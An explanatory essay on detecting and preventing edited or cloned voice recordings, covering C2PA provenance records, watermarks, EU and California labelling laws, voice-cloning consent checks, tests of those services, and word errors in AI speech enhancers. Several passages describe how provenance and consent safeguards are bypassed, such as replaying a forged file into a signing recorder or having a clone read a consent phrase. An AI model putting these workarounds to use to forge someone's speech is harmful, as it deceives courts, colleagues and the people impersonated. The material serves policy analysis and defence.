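Suppose the auditor's recorder supports Content Credentials. The auditor opens the call in an editing program, reduces the traffic noise, mutes the account number and exports a three-minute clip from 5:00 to 8:00. In simplified form, the clip's history might look like this, with all positions measured in the original call:

```
MANIFEST 1, written by the recorder
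  Actions        created (source: digital capture)
  Hard binding   hash of call.wav: 7f3a...
  Signature      recorder's certificate
  Time-stamp     2 March, 14:13

MANIFEST 2, written by the editing program
  Ingredient     call.wav (parent), see manifest 1
  Actions        1. opened     call.wav
                 2. enhanced   noise reduction, 0:00-12:00
                 3. edited     muted bank account number, 5:30-5:36
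                 4. trimmed    removed 0:00-5:00 and 8:00-12:00
                 All actions included: yes
  Hard binding   hash of clip.wav: c91e...
  Signature      editing program's certificate
  Time-stamp     3 March, 10:20
```

A colleague who receives the clip can confirm that nobody has changed it since 10:20 on 3 March. They can also see that the silence at 5:30 was an edit and that nine minutes are missing. The clip includes the first manifest, so if the company's lawyers have call.wav, they can check that it is the file the recorder signed on the day of the call.

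The history can't restore what the auditor left out. If the manager took the answer back at 9:00, the colleague would learn only that the call continued. The entry for noise reduction also lacks the settings that a forensic examiner would note.

Now suppose the auditor opens the original in a different program, deletes "not" and exports all 12 minutes. This program describes every change to the content in the same way:

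```
  Actions        1. opened     call.wav
                 2. edited
                 All actions included: yes
```

The signature is valid, the certificate is on the trust list and the hash matches. The colleague would learn that the file came from the recorder's original, when the program signed it and that somebody changed its content, but not where the change was, how long it lasted or that it reversed the manager's answer. Removing a cough at 2:00 would produce the same entry. The line saying that all actions are listed doesn't help, because the list is complete but vague.

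A program that reported "trimmed, 7:42.30 to 7:42.50" would be far more useful. The colleague still wouldn't have the missing word, but would have a specific reason to ask for the original. If the program had generated new sound around the cut, it could report the range it replaced, which is hard to work out from the sound afterwards. C2PA recommends that every action list state whether it is complete, but it doesn't require programs to give times.

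The file also does not record every editing step. In older implementation guidance, C2PA advises programs to write a manifest at significant events, such as an export, and as seldom as possible, partly because signing takes work. If the auditor deletes the word "not", restores it and then exports the recording, the program does not have to record either step.

### Redacting the history as well as the recording

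C2PA also uses "redaction" to mean removing an assertion from an earlier manifest, such as the recorder's location from manifest 1. This changes the file's history but not its sound, whereas muting the account number changes only the sound.

When a police department blurs a bystander's face in a video, a thumbnail stored in the camera's manifest may still show the face clearly. The department's software can remove that thumbnail or overwrite it with zeros, but it must then record in the new claim which assertion it removed. A viewer can see that a thumbnail is missing but can't recover it.

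Programs may not redact action lists or hard bindings, because without them nobody could follow the edits or check the file. This rule also makes careless entries permanent. If the editing program had written the digits of the account number into its description of the mute, a later program couldn't remove them without violating the standard.

Hashes create a smaller leak, because the old claim still lists the hash of a redacted assertion. If the assertion contained little except the name of one of 500 employees, someone could hash all 500 possibilities and look for a match. C2PA lets programs prevent this by adding 16 or 32 bytes of random data to the assertion before hashing it.

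These measures matter most to people who could be harmed if identified. A witness who films a beating may want to prove that the video is unaltered without revealing where they live. C2PA strongly encourages software makers to let people control which data goes into the record, and redaction can remove a location while keeping the hash and the action list. But if a device signs everything with the same certificate, someone could still link an anonymous video to another that the witness posted under their own name. Google avoided this on its Pixel 10 phone by using a new signing key for each photograph. A witness who still feels unsafe can strip the whole record, but then loses the proof.

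### Valid signatures on false statements

A signature shows which program or device made a statement and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the statement is true. Under C2PA's principles, the specification should provide no judgement about whether a history is good or bad.

The auditor could exploit this without breaking any cryptography. They could delete "not", discard the record of the edit, and play the result through a loudspeaker to the signing recorder. The recorder would sign a new original containing the forged sentence, and the file's statement that the sound had been captured would be true. The time-stamp offers some protection, since it comes from a separate service and would be later than the telephone company's record of the call. An examiner might also hear the acoustics of a second room behind the voices. A colleague who checked only for a valid signature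 would miss both clues.

Devices can also sign things they should not. In 2025 a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III camera could put a valid signature on a picture that the camera hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revoking them limited the damage, but it also left honest photographers' pictures without valid certificates.

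Golaszewski (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, calls C2PA promising but concludes that people shouldn't yet rely on it for high-stakes purposes, including legal evidence. This is a good reason not to treat a credential as proof by itself, but a weaker reason to ignore credentials altogether, because courts regularly use evidence that is open to challenge. A manifest time-stamped before a dispute began could support the auditor's testimony, much as a dated notebook entry would, provided that someone can also explain how the recorder signs its files.

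### Which devices and platforms keep the record

C2PA says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. The figure is self-reported and includes photographs, so it gives little idea of how many recorders, editors and platforms can carry the complete history of an audio or video file.

Support for credentials began with still pictures. Leica released the first camera with built-in credentials, the M11-P, in 2023, and Google added them to photographs from the Pixel 10 in 2025. Sony's PXW-Z300, a professional camcorder announced the same year, can sign the video it records. Adobe's editing program Premiere Pro attaches credentials to material made with its Generative Extend feature, which uses AI to lengthen shots and background sound. OpenAI added them to videos from its Sora generator. None of these products adds credentials to recordings made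 on the auditor's pocket recorder.

The record also has to survive publication. Platforms usually re-encode uploads, which breaks the hard binding, and many also discard metadata. They could validate the original manifest when they receive a file, then sign a new one for the re-encoded version. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open. A test of one video on eight platforms is too small to estimate how often credentials survive, and platforms may have changed since, but it covered most of the places where an ordinary viewer would have seen the video.

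An email attachment normally arrives unchanged, so the auditor's credentials would still be in the file when a colleague received it. They would be useful only if the colleague's player could read them.

### Using a watermark to find a lost record

If a platform strips a manifest, software may still be able to find a copy elsewhere. C2PA supports two ways of doing this, which it calls soft bindings. A fingerprint is a description computed from the sound or picture itself. A watermark is a signal that software hides in the content, for example as very small changes to the sound. The process with a watermark has four steps:

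1. Before publication, the editing program hides an identifier in the recording and stores the manifest under that identifier in an online repository.
2. A platform re-encodes the file and discards the manifest.
3. A viewer's software reads the identifier from the sound.
4. The software asks the repository for the manifest and displays it.

The recovered manifest describes the file that the editor published. Its hash won't match the re-encoded version, so the viewer can't use it to rule out later changes. Suppose the auditor publishes the genuine call with a watermark, and a forger then deletes "not". The watermark in the rest of the call may still lead the viewer to a valid history of the unedited recording. For this reason, C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. The viewer needs to compare the two recordings, which is possible only if the repository or publisher also makes the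 original available.

In published tests, audio watermarks tend to survive ordinary compression and mild noise better than deliberate removal. Speed changes, re-recording through a loudspeaker and neural codecs are harder to survive. Neural codecs are a particular problem because they rebuild the speech and may leave out a signal too faint for people to hear. Watermarks also have limited capacity. AudioSeal, which Meta published in 2024, can carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 different values, while a C2PA manifest has a 128-bit identifier. To find the right manifest, a repository would need a watermark with more capacity or some other way to narrow the search.

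Checking a file for a watermark also requires the right detector. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee on American federal evidence rules on 15 October 2026 that each company runs its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check a file. She also said that the systems will improve but never become completely reliable. A recording may still be synthetic even if software finds no watermark.

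### The EU duty to mark synthetic content

Provenance was voluntary until recently, and for most editing it still is. Two sets of rules now require marks on content from generative AI.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a short transition period for systems already on the market. The duty doesn't apply where the AI assists with standard editing, where it doesn't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning, or where the law authorises its use for detecting or prosecuting crime.

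A code of practice gives the details, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) dates the final text to 10 June 2026. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the legal duty applies either way. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

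### California's rules for generators, platforms and recorders

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on the same day, and SB 1000 amended it on 30 September. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), the act now covers providers of publicly accessible generative AI systems of any size, not just those with more than a million monthly users. As far as is technically feasible, they must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. Directly or through a link to a website, the disclosure must identify the provider and the system, give the date and time, include a unique identifier, and state whether the system created or altered the content.

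Providers must also offer a free tool for reading these disclosures, which must not reveal personal data without the person's informed consent. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029, an exemption that could cover people who speak through a clone of their former voice. According to TechInformed, the penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

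The minimum disclosure required by law is almost as vague as the manifest that recorded the change only as "edited". A disclosure that a named system altered the auditor's call on 3 March would satisfy much of California's list without showing which word had changed.

California exempts minor modifications. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, lists cropping, sharpening, changing the file format, and removing noise or background sound from audio. The EU exception depends more on whether the meaning changes. The difference shows when the two are applied to the auditor's call:

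| Edit | EU Article 50(2) | California, using the June list |
|---|---|---|
| AI reduces the traffic noise | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| AI isolates the manager's voice and removes a faint "Say no" | Exemption doubtful, since the meaning may change | Exempt on a literal reading |
| A plain splice removes "not" | Probably outside the duty, since nothing is generated | Probably outside the duty |
| A neural editor removes "not" and generates new sound at the join | Mark required | Disclosure required |
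| A neural editor inserts "whole" | Mark required | Disclosure required |

Neither law requires a label on the simplest forgery in the table. A forger can also run a public model such as VoiceCraft at home and remove any marking step from the code. The laws are therefore more useful for identifying the ordinary output of commercial generators than for exposing someone who is trying to deceive.

The California bill's author acknowledged that visible labels can also suggest that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content suspect, whether or not either is true. The June version of the bill dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. Labels might also make genuine recordings easier to dismiss, depending on how audiences react to them.

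A 2025 California law, AB 853, requires large platforms to detect standard provenance data from 1 January 2027 and to let users inspect it. Where technically feasible, they may not knowingly strip it. According to LexBlog, the law covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. This addresses the weakness that The Washington Post's test exposed, at least for services that have to obey California law.

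From 1 January 2028, the same law requires makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to build in a disclosure about the device and the time of recording. The requirement applies only to models first produced for sale in the state from that date. The auditor's present recorder could remain in use for years, as could the older phones of people who can't afford to replace them. These devices can't write a signed history, so an investigator who treats its absence as a sign of tampering would be penalising the owner for having old equipment.

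## The view that editing tools should require consent and refuse some requests

A signed history can show the auditor's colleague that somebody edited the call, but only after the auditor has made and sent the edited file. People who want stricter rules would act earlier. They think users should need a person's consent before using software to change that person's recorded words, and that software makers should refuse some requests outright.

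Their case depends partly on timing. When the auditor deletes "not", the manager doesn't know, the colleague hasn't received anything and no court is involved, so only the company that made the editing program can prevent the change. After the file is exported, the company can't control where it goes.

They also argue that people seldom have an innocent reason for changing what someone else said without asking them. A podcaster who corrects a date in their own speech has already consented, and a dubbing studio can ask the actor. The trainer's classroom forgery is an exception, though the trainer could ask the manager or record an invented call instead. The argument doesn't apply to muting the account number, because that doesn't make anyone appear to say something new.

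The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for the advocacy group, makes the legal case for this view. Under American consumer law, a business practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The group argues that victims of voice cloning can't avoid the injury because most have never used the service that cloned their voices.

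Some of the people who might benefit from synthetic voices want these protections too. In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), a project to design text-to-speech software with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, participants asked for explicit consent, openness about synthetic speech and accountability for misuse. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) adds that people should be able to track, update and withdraw their consent. Withdrawal has limited effect on recordings, because a company that deletes a voice clone can't retrieve files users have already exported.

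### How software checks consent

The simplest check is a box that users tick to say they have permission. This doesn't verify that they do, although a false answer may count against them later.

A spoken check is harder to pass. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a demonstration that works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a new sentence in which the speaker consents to cloning and names the cloning software.
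2. The speaker reads the sentence aloud, preferably into a live microphone with no option to upload a file.
3. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording and compares it with the sentence.
4. If they match, the cloning model starts and learns the voice from that same recording.

Because the sentence is new each time, a user can't use an old recording of the speaker. The last step also ensures that the cloned voice belongs to the person who consented.

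Many services clone from other recordings, such as an old interview, and then have to check that the same person is speaking in both. In speaker verification, a neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that describes the voice. Software can compare two embeddings *a* and *b* by calculating their cosine similarity:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), then *s* = 24/25, or 0.96. If *b* = (4, −3), *s* is 0. The service accepts the match if *s* exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold rejects more impostors, but also more genuine speakers who have a cold or a poor microphone.

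Speechify, an American text-to-speech company, added a voice-matching check for software developers in August 2026. According to its API notice, the system now rejects a correctly read phrase if the voice differs from the sample, so an account holder can't consent on someone else's behalf.

A forger can get around these safeguards by cloning the voice on a service with weaker checks and having the clone read the phrase, a problem Hugging Face acknowledges. Matching the voice adds little protection because a good clone sounds like its target. The service would also have to detect that the speech was synthetic or came from a loudspeaker.

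A more basic gap is that these checks run when a user creates a voice clone, which someone editing a recording may never do. Deleting "not" requires only a plain splice, and an infilling editor takes the voice from the surrounding speech. To protect the manager, the software would have to tell the two speakers on the call apart, work out whose words the auditor was changing and ask that person for consent at that moment.

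### Blocked voices, accounts, watermarks and reviewers

To block the voices of public figures, a service can store a voice embedding for each person on a list and compare every new sample with these embeddings. The list protects only the people on it, and may not protect them reliably. Michigan Public's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (May 2024) reported on research in which popular tools let users impersonate political leaders.

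Identifying account holders may deter forgery and can help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't prevent it. A name and an email address are weak identification because anyone can invent them. Payment details are better, unless the card is stolen. When another business builds an app on a voice service, the service may be able to identify only that business, not the person using the app. Speechify (2026) lets such businesses attach a code for each user, so that it can block one abuser without cutting off everyone else, but the code is optional.

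A watermark can connect a recording to the company whose software generated it. Speechify cites California's AI Transparency Act as its reason for running a public checker, which reports only whether a clip carries Speechify's watermark. To trace a clip to a person, investigators would also need the company to have logged which account generated it. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish text-to-speech system, acknowledges that the system doesn't yet watermark its output.

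Human reviewers can consider context that software misses. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), from a company that makes talking videos, says that its platform combines automated and human moderation and requires verified consent. But reviewers are more likely to catch threats and obvious scams than a forged sentence such as "I did approve the payment", which looks like ordinary business to anyone who doesn't know what the manager really said.

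### The Consumer Reports assessment

In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports tested whether six voice-cloning companies applied safeguards like these, and summarised the results in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The researchers tried to clone an employee's voice on each service using existing audio, according to IT Brew (2025).

| Service | Check on consent | Way round it |
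|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | Ticking a box or making a similar statement | Ticking the box |
| Resemble AI | Recording the first voice sample live | Playing the employee's recording from a computer |
| Descript | Recording a spoken consent statement | Using a statement cloned on another service |

Consumer Reports concluded that the first four services had no meaningful barrier. NBC Miami included Resemble AI in its count of five services with easily bypassed safeguards, and described Descript's check as somewhat effective. The researchers didn't consider the Resemble AI clone made from played-back audio a "compelling" impersonation.

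Cost was not much of an obstacle to cloning a voice. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript charged nothing, and Claburn reported in The Register that they required only a name and an email address to open an account.

The test covered six products and used recordings of one employee. It shows that a person could clone a voice without the speaker's consent, but not how often people do so or how many of the clones deceive anyone. Consumer Reports asked companies to add a technical check that the speaker has consented. In its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025), it also urged the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to finish a rule against impersonating individuals.

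### What the companies have changed since

PlayHT no longer exists as a separate service. Its competitor ElevenLabs says in *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026* that Meta bought PlayHT in July 2025 and shut down its developer service that December.

ElevenLabs had already restricted cloning in early 2023, after 4chan users shared clips in the voices of celebrities. It stopped free users from creating custom voices and promised to ban abusive accounts, as Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reported. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, the company told Consumer Reports that it screened customers, used a spoken test called voice CAPTCHA, blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures and was adding signed C2PA metadata. This is hard to reconcile with Consumer Reports' finding that its testers needed only to tick a box,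 unless the company applied the voice test to only some kinds of clone.

On 27 July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify after testing its consumer products with free and paid accounts. Speechify Studio asked users to read a script, but according to the complaint it accepted a recording of different words, and users could avoid the reading by uploading a file. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat a message from a 2024 robocall that told people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The software also read out demands for gift cards, a false tax warning and a plea for bail money from a supposed grandchild. No regulator has ruled on the group's allegations.

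Speechify announced verified consent for its developer service on 13 August, about two weeks after the complaint, though the dates alone don't show that the complaint led to the change. Developers had previously sent only the speaker's name and email address. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that the speaker now has to read a single-use phrase and that the company switched off the old method on 23 September. Speechify gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unverified cloning a safety liability.

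The change does much of what Consumer Reports had asked for. But the guide covers only the developer service and doesn't say whether the same check applies in Speechify Studio, which the Consumer Federation of America had tested. Clones that users made before the change still work.

### Written policies and tested behaviour

Written rules on impersonation are generally strict. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on 9 October, treats even a failed attempt to break the rules as a violation. The company says it considers the purpose and circumstances of the content, and users can appeal against its decisions. Courts, police forces and prosecutors need written approval to use its services.

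Microsoft requires the speaker to record a statement agreeing that the customer may create and use a synthetic version of their voice, and compares that recording with the voice in the training data. Speechify's terms forbid deceptive clones made without explicit consent. Yet the Consumer Federation of America found that Speechify offered in its marketing to "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" for pranks.

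Companies that make general AI assistants have broader rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using a person's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited impersonating someone without explicit disclosure in order to deceive, but allowed exceptions for educational, documentary and artistic work. OpenAI's rule gives more weight to the speaker's consent than Google's, which follows the deception view. Both policies would prohibit forging evidence in a manager's voice.

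Applying such rules to an edit is harder. An assistant that can run code can remove the sound between 7:42.30 and 7:42.50 with an ordinary audio program. If the auditor gives only those two times, without mentioning a voice, deception or evidence, the request looks the same as one to cut a cough. The assistant would have to transcribe the passage before and after the cut to find that the cut had reversed the answer.

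The tests by Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America covered voice cloning and newly generated speech. They found that some companies didn't enforce their own rules even against crude scams, but they don't show how often an editor or an assistant would refuse to change one word in an existing recording.

### Friction as a middle course

Friction means making an edit slower or more visible without forbidding it. When the auditor selects the word "not" to cut it, the editing program could prompt for the speaker's identity and the file's purpose, warn that the cut reverses the answer, or impose a delay. It could also make the cut but export only a version with a tone where the word was.

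Customers must apply to use Microsoft's professional voice service and describe how they will use the voice. When they later set up the speaker's profile, the uses they list must be consistent with that application, and the company name they enter must match the one in the speaker's recorded statement. A customer who lies about the purpose therefore has to keep the story consistent across several records, including the speaker's recording.

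The best evidence that prompts change behaviour comes from social media. In a Twitter experiment that Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico published in 2022, some users saw a prompt asking them to reconsider before they posted a reply that software had classed as offensive. They went on to post 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who saw no prompt. Angry users may welcome a chance to reconsider, but a prompt in an editing program would probably have less effect on a forger, who has already decided what to do, than on a careless producer who shortens a quotation without noticing that its meaning has changed.

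### The cloned principal in Baltimore County

A case from a school near Baltimore shows why the choice of safeguard matters. On 17 January 2024, a clip began to circulate in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) reported in *‘Life will never be the same’* that it appeared on an Instagram account with 261,000 followers. Eiswert received threats of violence, according to WMAR's *Disgraced ex Pikesville High athletic director sentenced for using AI*.

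Police and prosecutors said that the school's athletics director, Dazhon Darien, had used AI software to generate the recording. The Banner reported that he was arrested more than three months after the recording appeared. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to disrupting school operations, acknowledging the evidence against him without admitting guilt. Newsday reported that he was sentenced to four months in jail. Eiswert later settled a lawsuit against Darien and the school system.

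A list of blocked public figures would not have helped, since few lists would include a high school principal. The forger could have ticked a consent box in a second. A filter for hateful language might have stopped this script, but it would have let through a forged sentence about approving a payment, which could also have cost a principal his job.

A fresh consent phrase with a voice match would have had the best chance of preventing the clip, because Eiswert would have had to read the phrase himself. But it would have worked only if the software maker had also guarded against a clone reading the phrase. None of these checks would have applied if the forger had used a public model on his own computer.

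A watermark and an account record could have shortened the three months, though they could not have prevented someone from making the clip. The school could have run the clip through public detectors on the first day, and the police would have known from a positive result which company to approach. That might have reduced the harm to Eiswert more than the eventual sentence did.

### What checks cost and whom they miss

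Consent checks can prevent some forgeries even though, as critics often point out first, anyone who runs an openly available model such as VoiceCraft can delete them. Some people won't install such a model. As an invented example, suppose 100 people want to forge a recording and 70 of them first try a commercial service. If its checks stop 40, and 15 of those then switch to a public model, there are 25 fewer forgeries. The real numbers are hard to estimate. NBC Miami noted that there is little research even on how often audio scams use AI.

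Users can also lie about their purpose, but asking for it may still help to convict a forger. If the auditor called the edit "staff training" and the file later reached federal investigators, the false answer could help to prove the intent that section 1519 requires.

Such records worry people who edit sensitive material for good reasons. A journalist may need to disguise a source's voice, and a lawyer may be working on a confidential call that no moderator should hear. A thief could also use a stored consent recording to clone the speaker's voice. *Alania-2* describes some ways to limit the risk. Its software calculates speaker embeddings in memory without storing them, and the company deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. But in a case like Eiswert's, where the arrest took three months, the upload would have been deleted long before the police asked for it. Keeping the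 account and the consent statement longer than the uploaded recordings is a reasonable compromise.

Some people can't give spoken consent. Someone who has lost their larynx, for example, can't read a new phrase aloud to approve a clone of their former voice. Moderation can also hurt these users. ElevenLabs banned a woman with motor neurone disease soon after its software had restored her voice, then apologised and reinstated her. She suspected that an automatic filter had flagged one of her words, and said a person had then imposed the ban. A service could let a clinician confirm such a user's identity and consent, and keep the voice working during an appeal.

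Dead people also can't read a phrase aloud to give consent. A strict consent rule would have barred the video that Pelkey's family made of him in Arizona, including any version that clearly credited the words to his sister. A company could accept consent from the next of kin, but that would show only what the family wanted.

Satirists have the opposite problem, because the people they imitate can consent but would often refuse. Under its *Impersonation policy*, YouTube considers parody and satire when someone asks it to remove a video. YouTube can judge the finished video, with its title and audience, whereas an editing program has only the requested words and the user's explanation. Allowing parody with a permanent mark would be fairer than refusing it, since the mark would usually stop a forgery from deceiving people without spoiling a joke.

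Litigants often have to alter genuine recordings. The manager's lawyer may need to mute an account number before filing the call, export the clip from 7:20 to 8:00, or show the judge how easily someone could have removed "not". A program that refused any edit to a recording described as evidence would block all three, and lawyers would learn not to mention the court. ElevenLabs' approval rule could also affect the two sides differently, because a prosecutor would need permission to clean up a recording with its software but a defendant's private lawyer would not. Defenders of refusals can answer most of these complaints by narrowing what the tools refuse, for example to unmarked changes to what someone said. The lawyer could then still put a tone over the account number and make a labelled demonstration.

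## Whether AI enhancement recovers detail or invents it

Some AI enhancers change the words in a recording. The risk depends largely on whether the enhancer turns down parts of the recorded sound or generates new sound to replace it. A program designed not to make unmarked changes to what someone said would probably still reduce the traffic noise in the auditor's call, because noise reduction isn't meant to change any words.

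### How a classical filter turns sound down

The Wiener filter, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, is a standard example of the older approach. The software divides the recording into short moments and narrow frequency bands. In each band it estimates the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the power of the speech divided by the power of the noise, and multiplies the sound by a gain:

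*G* = SNR / (1 + SNR)

The formula minimizes the sum of two errors, the speech that is lost and the noise that remains. If *S* is the speech power and *N* the noise power, a gain of *G* produces an error of (1 − *G*)²*S* from lost speech and *G*²*N* from remaining noise. The sum is smallest when *G* = *S*/(*S* + *N*). If the speech has three times the power of the noise, *G* is 3/4, so the software keeps 75% of the amplitude in that band.

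The gain applies equally to speech and noise, so the ratio within the band is still 3 afterwards. The recording sounds cleaner because the software turns down the noisiest bands the most. Turning bands down can remove part of a word but can't add one. If the traffic has nine times the power of the *t* in "not", *G* is 0.1 and the *t* loses 90% of its amplitude. A poor estimate of the noise can also delete a consonant that people could hear before, or leave random chirps that engineers call musical noise.

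### How a generative enhancer can produce a clear wrong word

Newer enhancers use neural networks trained on clean speech and noisy copies of it. A predictive network learns to output one best estimate of the clean speech. If it can't distinguish two consonants, training to minimise the average error pushes the output towards a blend of them, which tends to sound faint or blurred. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* that predictive models often suppress too much of the speech in severe noise.

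A generative enhancer instead draws one plausible clean signal, *x*, given the noisy recording, *y*. By Bayes' theorem,

*p*(*x* | *y*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *x*) *p*(*x*).

The term *p*(*y* | *x*) measures how well a candidate fits the noisy recording, and *p*(*x*) measures how common such speech is, as learned from the model's training data. In loud noise, many candidates fit the recording almost equally well, so the choice depends mostly on what people usually say.

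Suppose that in another call the manager says, "I can't approve the payment," and traffic covers most of the *t*. The noisy sound fits "can't" twice as well as "can", but the model has learned that "can" is six times as likely in that position. The odds are 6 to 2 in favour of "can", so the software produces the wrong word in three runs out of four. A real model works with patterns of sound rather than a list of words, but it can make the same mistake. The wrong word sounds as clear as the right one would, and nothing in the output shows that the word was uncertain.

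### Word errors in recent tests

Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PASE*, call wrong words in enhanced speech "linguistic hallucinations" and changes to the speaker's voice "acoustic hallucinations". They added noise to 1,000 clips of audiobook readings from the LibriTTS collection, and echo to about half of them. A speech recogniser had a word error rate of 14.4% on the noisy clips and 21.3% once Adobe Enhance Speech V2, a commercial tool, had processed them. Yet a program that predicts listeners' ratings scored Adobe's output 4.09 out of 5 for naturalness and the clean recordings 3.26.

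In *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), twenty people transcribed clean, noisy and enhanced clips from the EARS-WHAM collection. The clips averaged about 11 seconds, and listeners could replay them and mark words they couldn't make out. They got 85.6% of the words right in the noisy clips, but only 69.0% in clips processed by SGMSE+, a generative enhancer. Yet SGMSE+ had the best score from one program that estimates sound quality.

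The table gives word error rates from three tests. It shows the lowest and highest rates where a test covered several enhancers of one type.

| Test | Transcribed by | Noisy | Predictive enhancers | Generative enhancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Oliveira and colleagues, EARS-WHAM | 20 people | 14.4% | 18.8–22.3% | 23.3–31.0%, including hybrids |
| Rong and colleagues, LibriTTS | Software | 14.4% | 9.9% | 7.5–45.9% |
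| Wang and colleagues, LibriSpeech in heavy noise | Software | 12.0% | 10.0–11.3% | 7.1–34.9% |

These figures include missing words as well as wrong and added ones, so they are not rates of invention. When de Oliveira and colleagues ran speech recognisers on a larger set of enhanced clips, most errors were substitutions. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) describes hallucinations as virtually non-existent in predictive models. The recordings that people most want to enhance are badly degraded or ambiguous, and the paper says that generative models tend to produce gibberish from such input.

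The lowest rates in the last two rows show that a generative enhancer can also help. They belong to PASE and to L3-SE, which Wang and colleagues built. Both systems use training methods intended to keep the original words. However, each team designed the test in which its own system did best. In the PASE team's test, PASE roughly halved the error rate, from 14.4% to 7.5%. Wang and colleagues tested PASE over the same range of noise levels, with similar audiobook speech and a different recogniser, and found an error rate of 7.7% both before and after processing.

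Recognisers also use context to guess words, so they can be a poor substitute for human listeners. One recogniser got 95.0% of the words right in the noisy EARS-WHAM clips, almost ten percentage points more than the human listeners did. The human test used only 30 source recordings, and the researchers trained all five enhancers on a single dataset, so other systems might do better.

Ratings of sound quality don't show whether enhancement recovered detail or invented it either. In a 2025 competition, listeners preferred some generative systems to the best predictive one. But *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) notes that the listeners rated only overall quality and had no reference recording, so they could hardly penalise a wrong word that sounded natural.

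Changes to the voice matter when people dispute who was speaking. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Adobe's output scored 0.60 for similarity to the original speaker, while the unprocessed noisy clips scored 0.77. SWGDE advises examiners who plan to use speaker recognition to choose only processing that doesn't affect the recognition results.

### Hearing words that a transcript suggests

People also fill in speech they can't hear. In an experiment published in 1970, the psychologist Richard Warren replaced an *s* in "legislatures" with a cough, and 19 of his 20 listeners said that no speech sound was missing.

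A suggested transcript can have a similar effect. In 2011, the phonetician Helen Fraser and two colleagues published an experiment using an emergency call from a New Zealand murder case. Some people had claimed to hear a confession in the call. Listeners rarely reported the disputed phrase until the researchers suggested it. Many then heard it, and the impression tended to persist. Jurors at the Murdaugh trial also had two competing versions in mind when they heard the slowed recording.

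An enhanced copy could influence listeners in the same way. Someone who has heard a clean voice say "I can approve the payment" may then hear "can" in the noisy original and mistake this for confirmation. A transcript-driven editor adds to the problem because it displays an automatic transcript, which may be wrong, while the user listens. To reduce the risk, people should transcribe the original before they see a transcript or hear an enhanced copy.

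### Enlarging a picture

Enlarging a picture requires values for pixels that the camera didn't record. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies the closest recorded pixel, which produces visible blocks. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. If those four have brightness values of 40, 60, 80 and 100, a new pixel at their centre gets 70.

Bicubic interpolation fits smooth curves through the sixteen nearest pixels, as *Re-scaling* explains. It keeps edges sharper but can overshoot. In one common version, a row with the values 0, 100, 100 and 100 gives about 106 midway between the two middle pixels, which is brighter than any recorded pixel in the row. When this happens along an edge, it creates a pale halo that wasn't in the scene. The error is small, though, and anyone can calculate it from the formula.

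Learned super-resolution uses a network trained on large pictures and shrunken copies of them. Given a small picture, the network predicts a large one that could have produced it, but many large pictures could have produced the same small one. If 16 pixels have been averaged into one with a value of 50, all 16 could have been 50, or eight could have been 0 and eight 100, in thousands of arrangements. The network's output depends on patterns in its training pictures, so a blurred dark patch in somebody's hand could become a sharp telephone or a sharp pistol.

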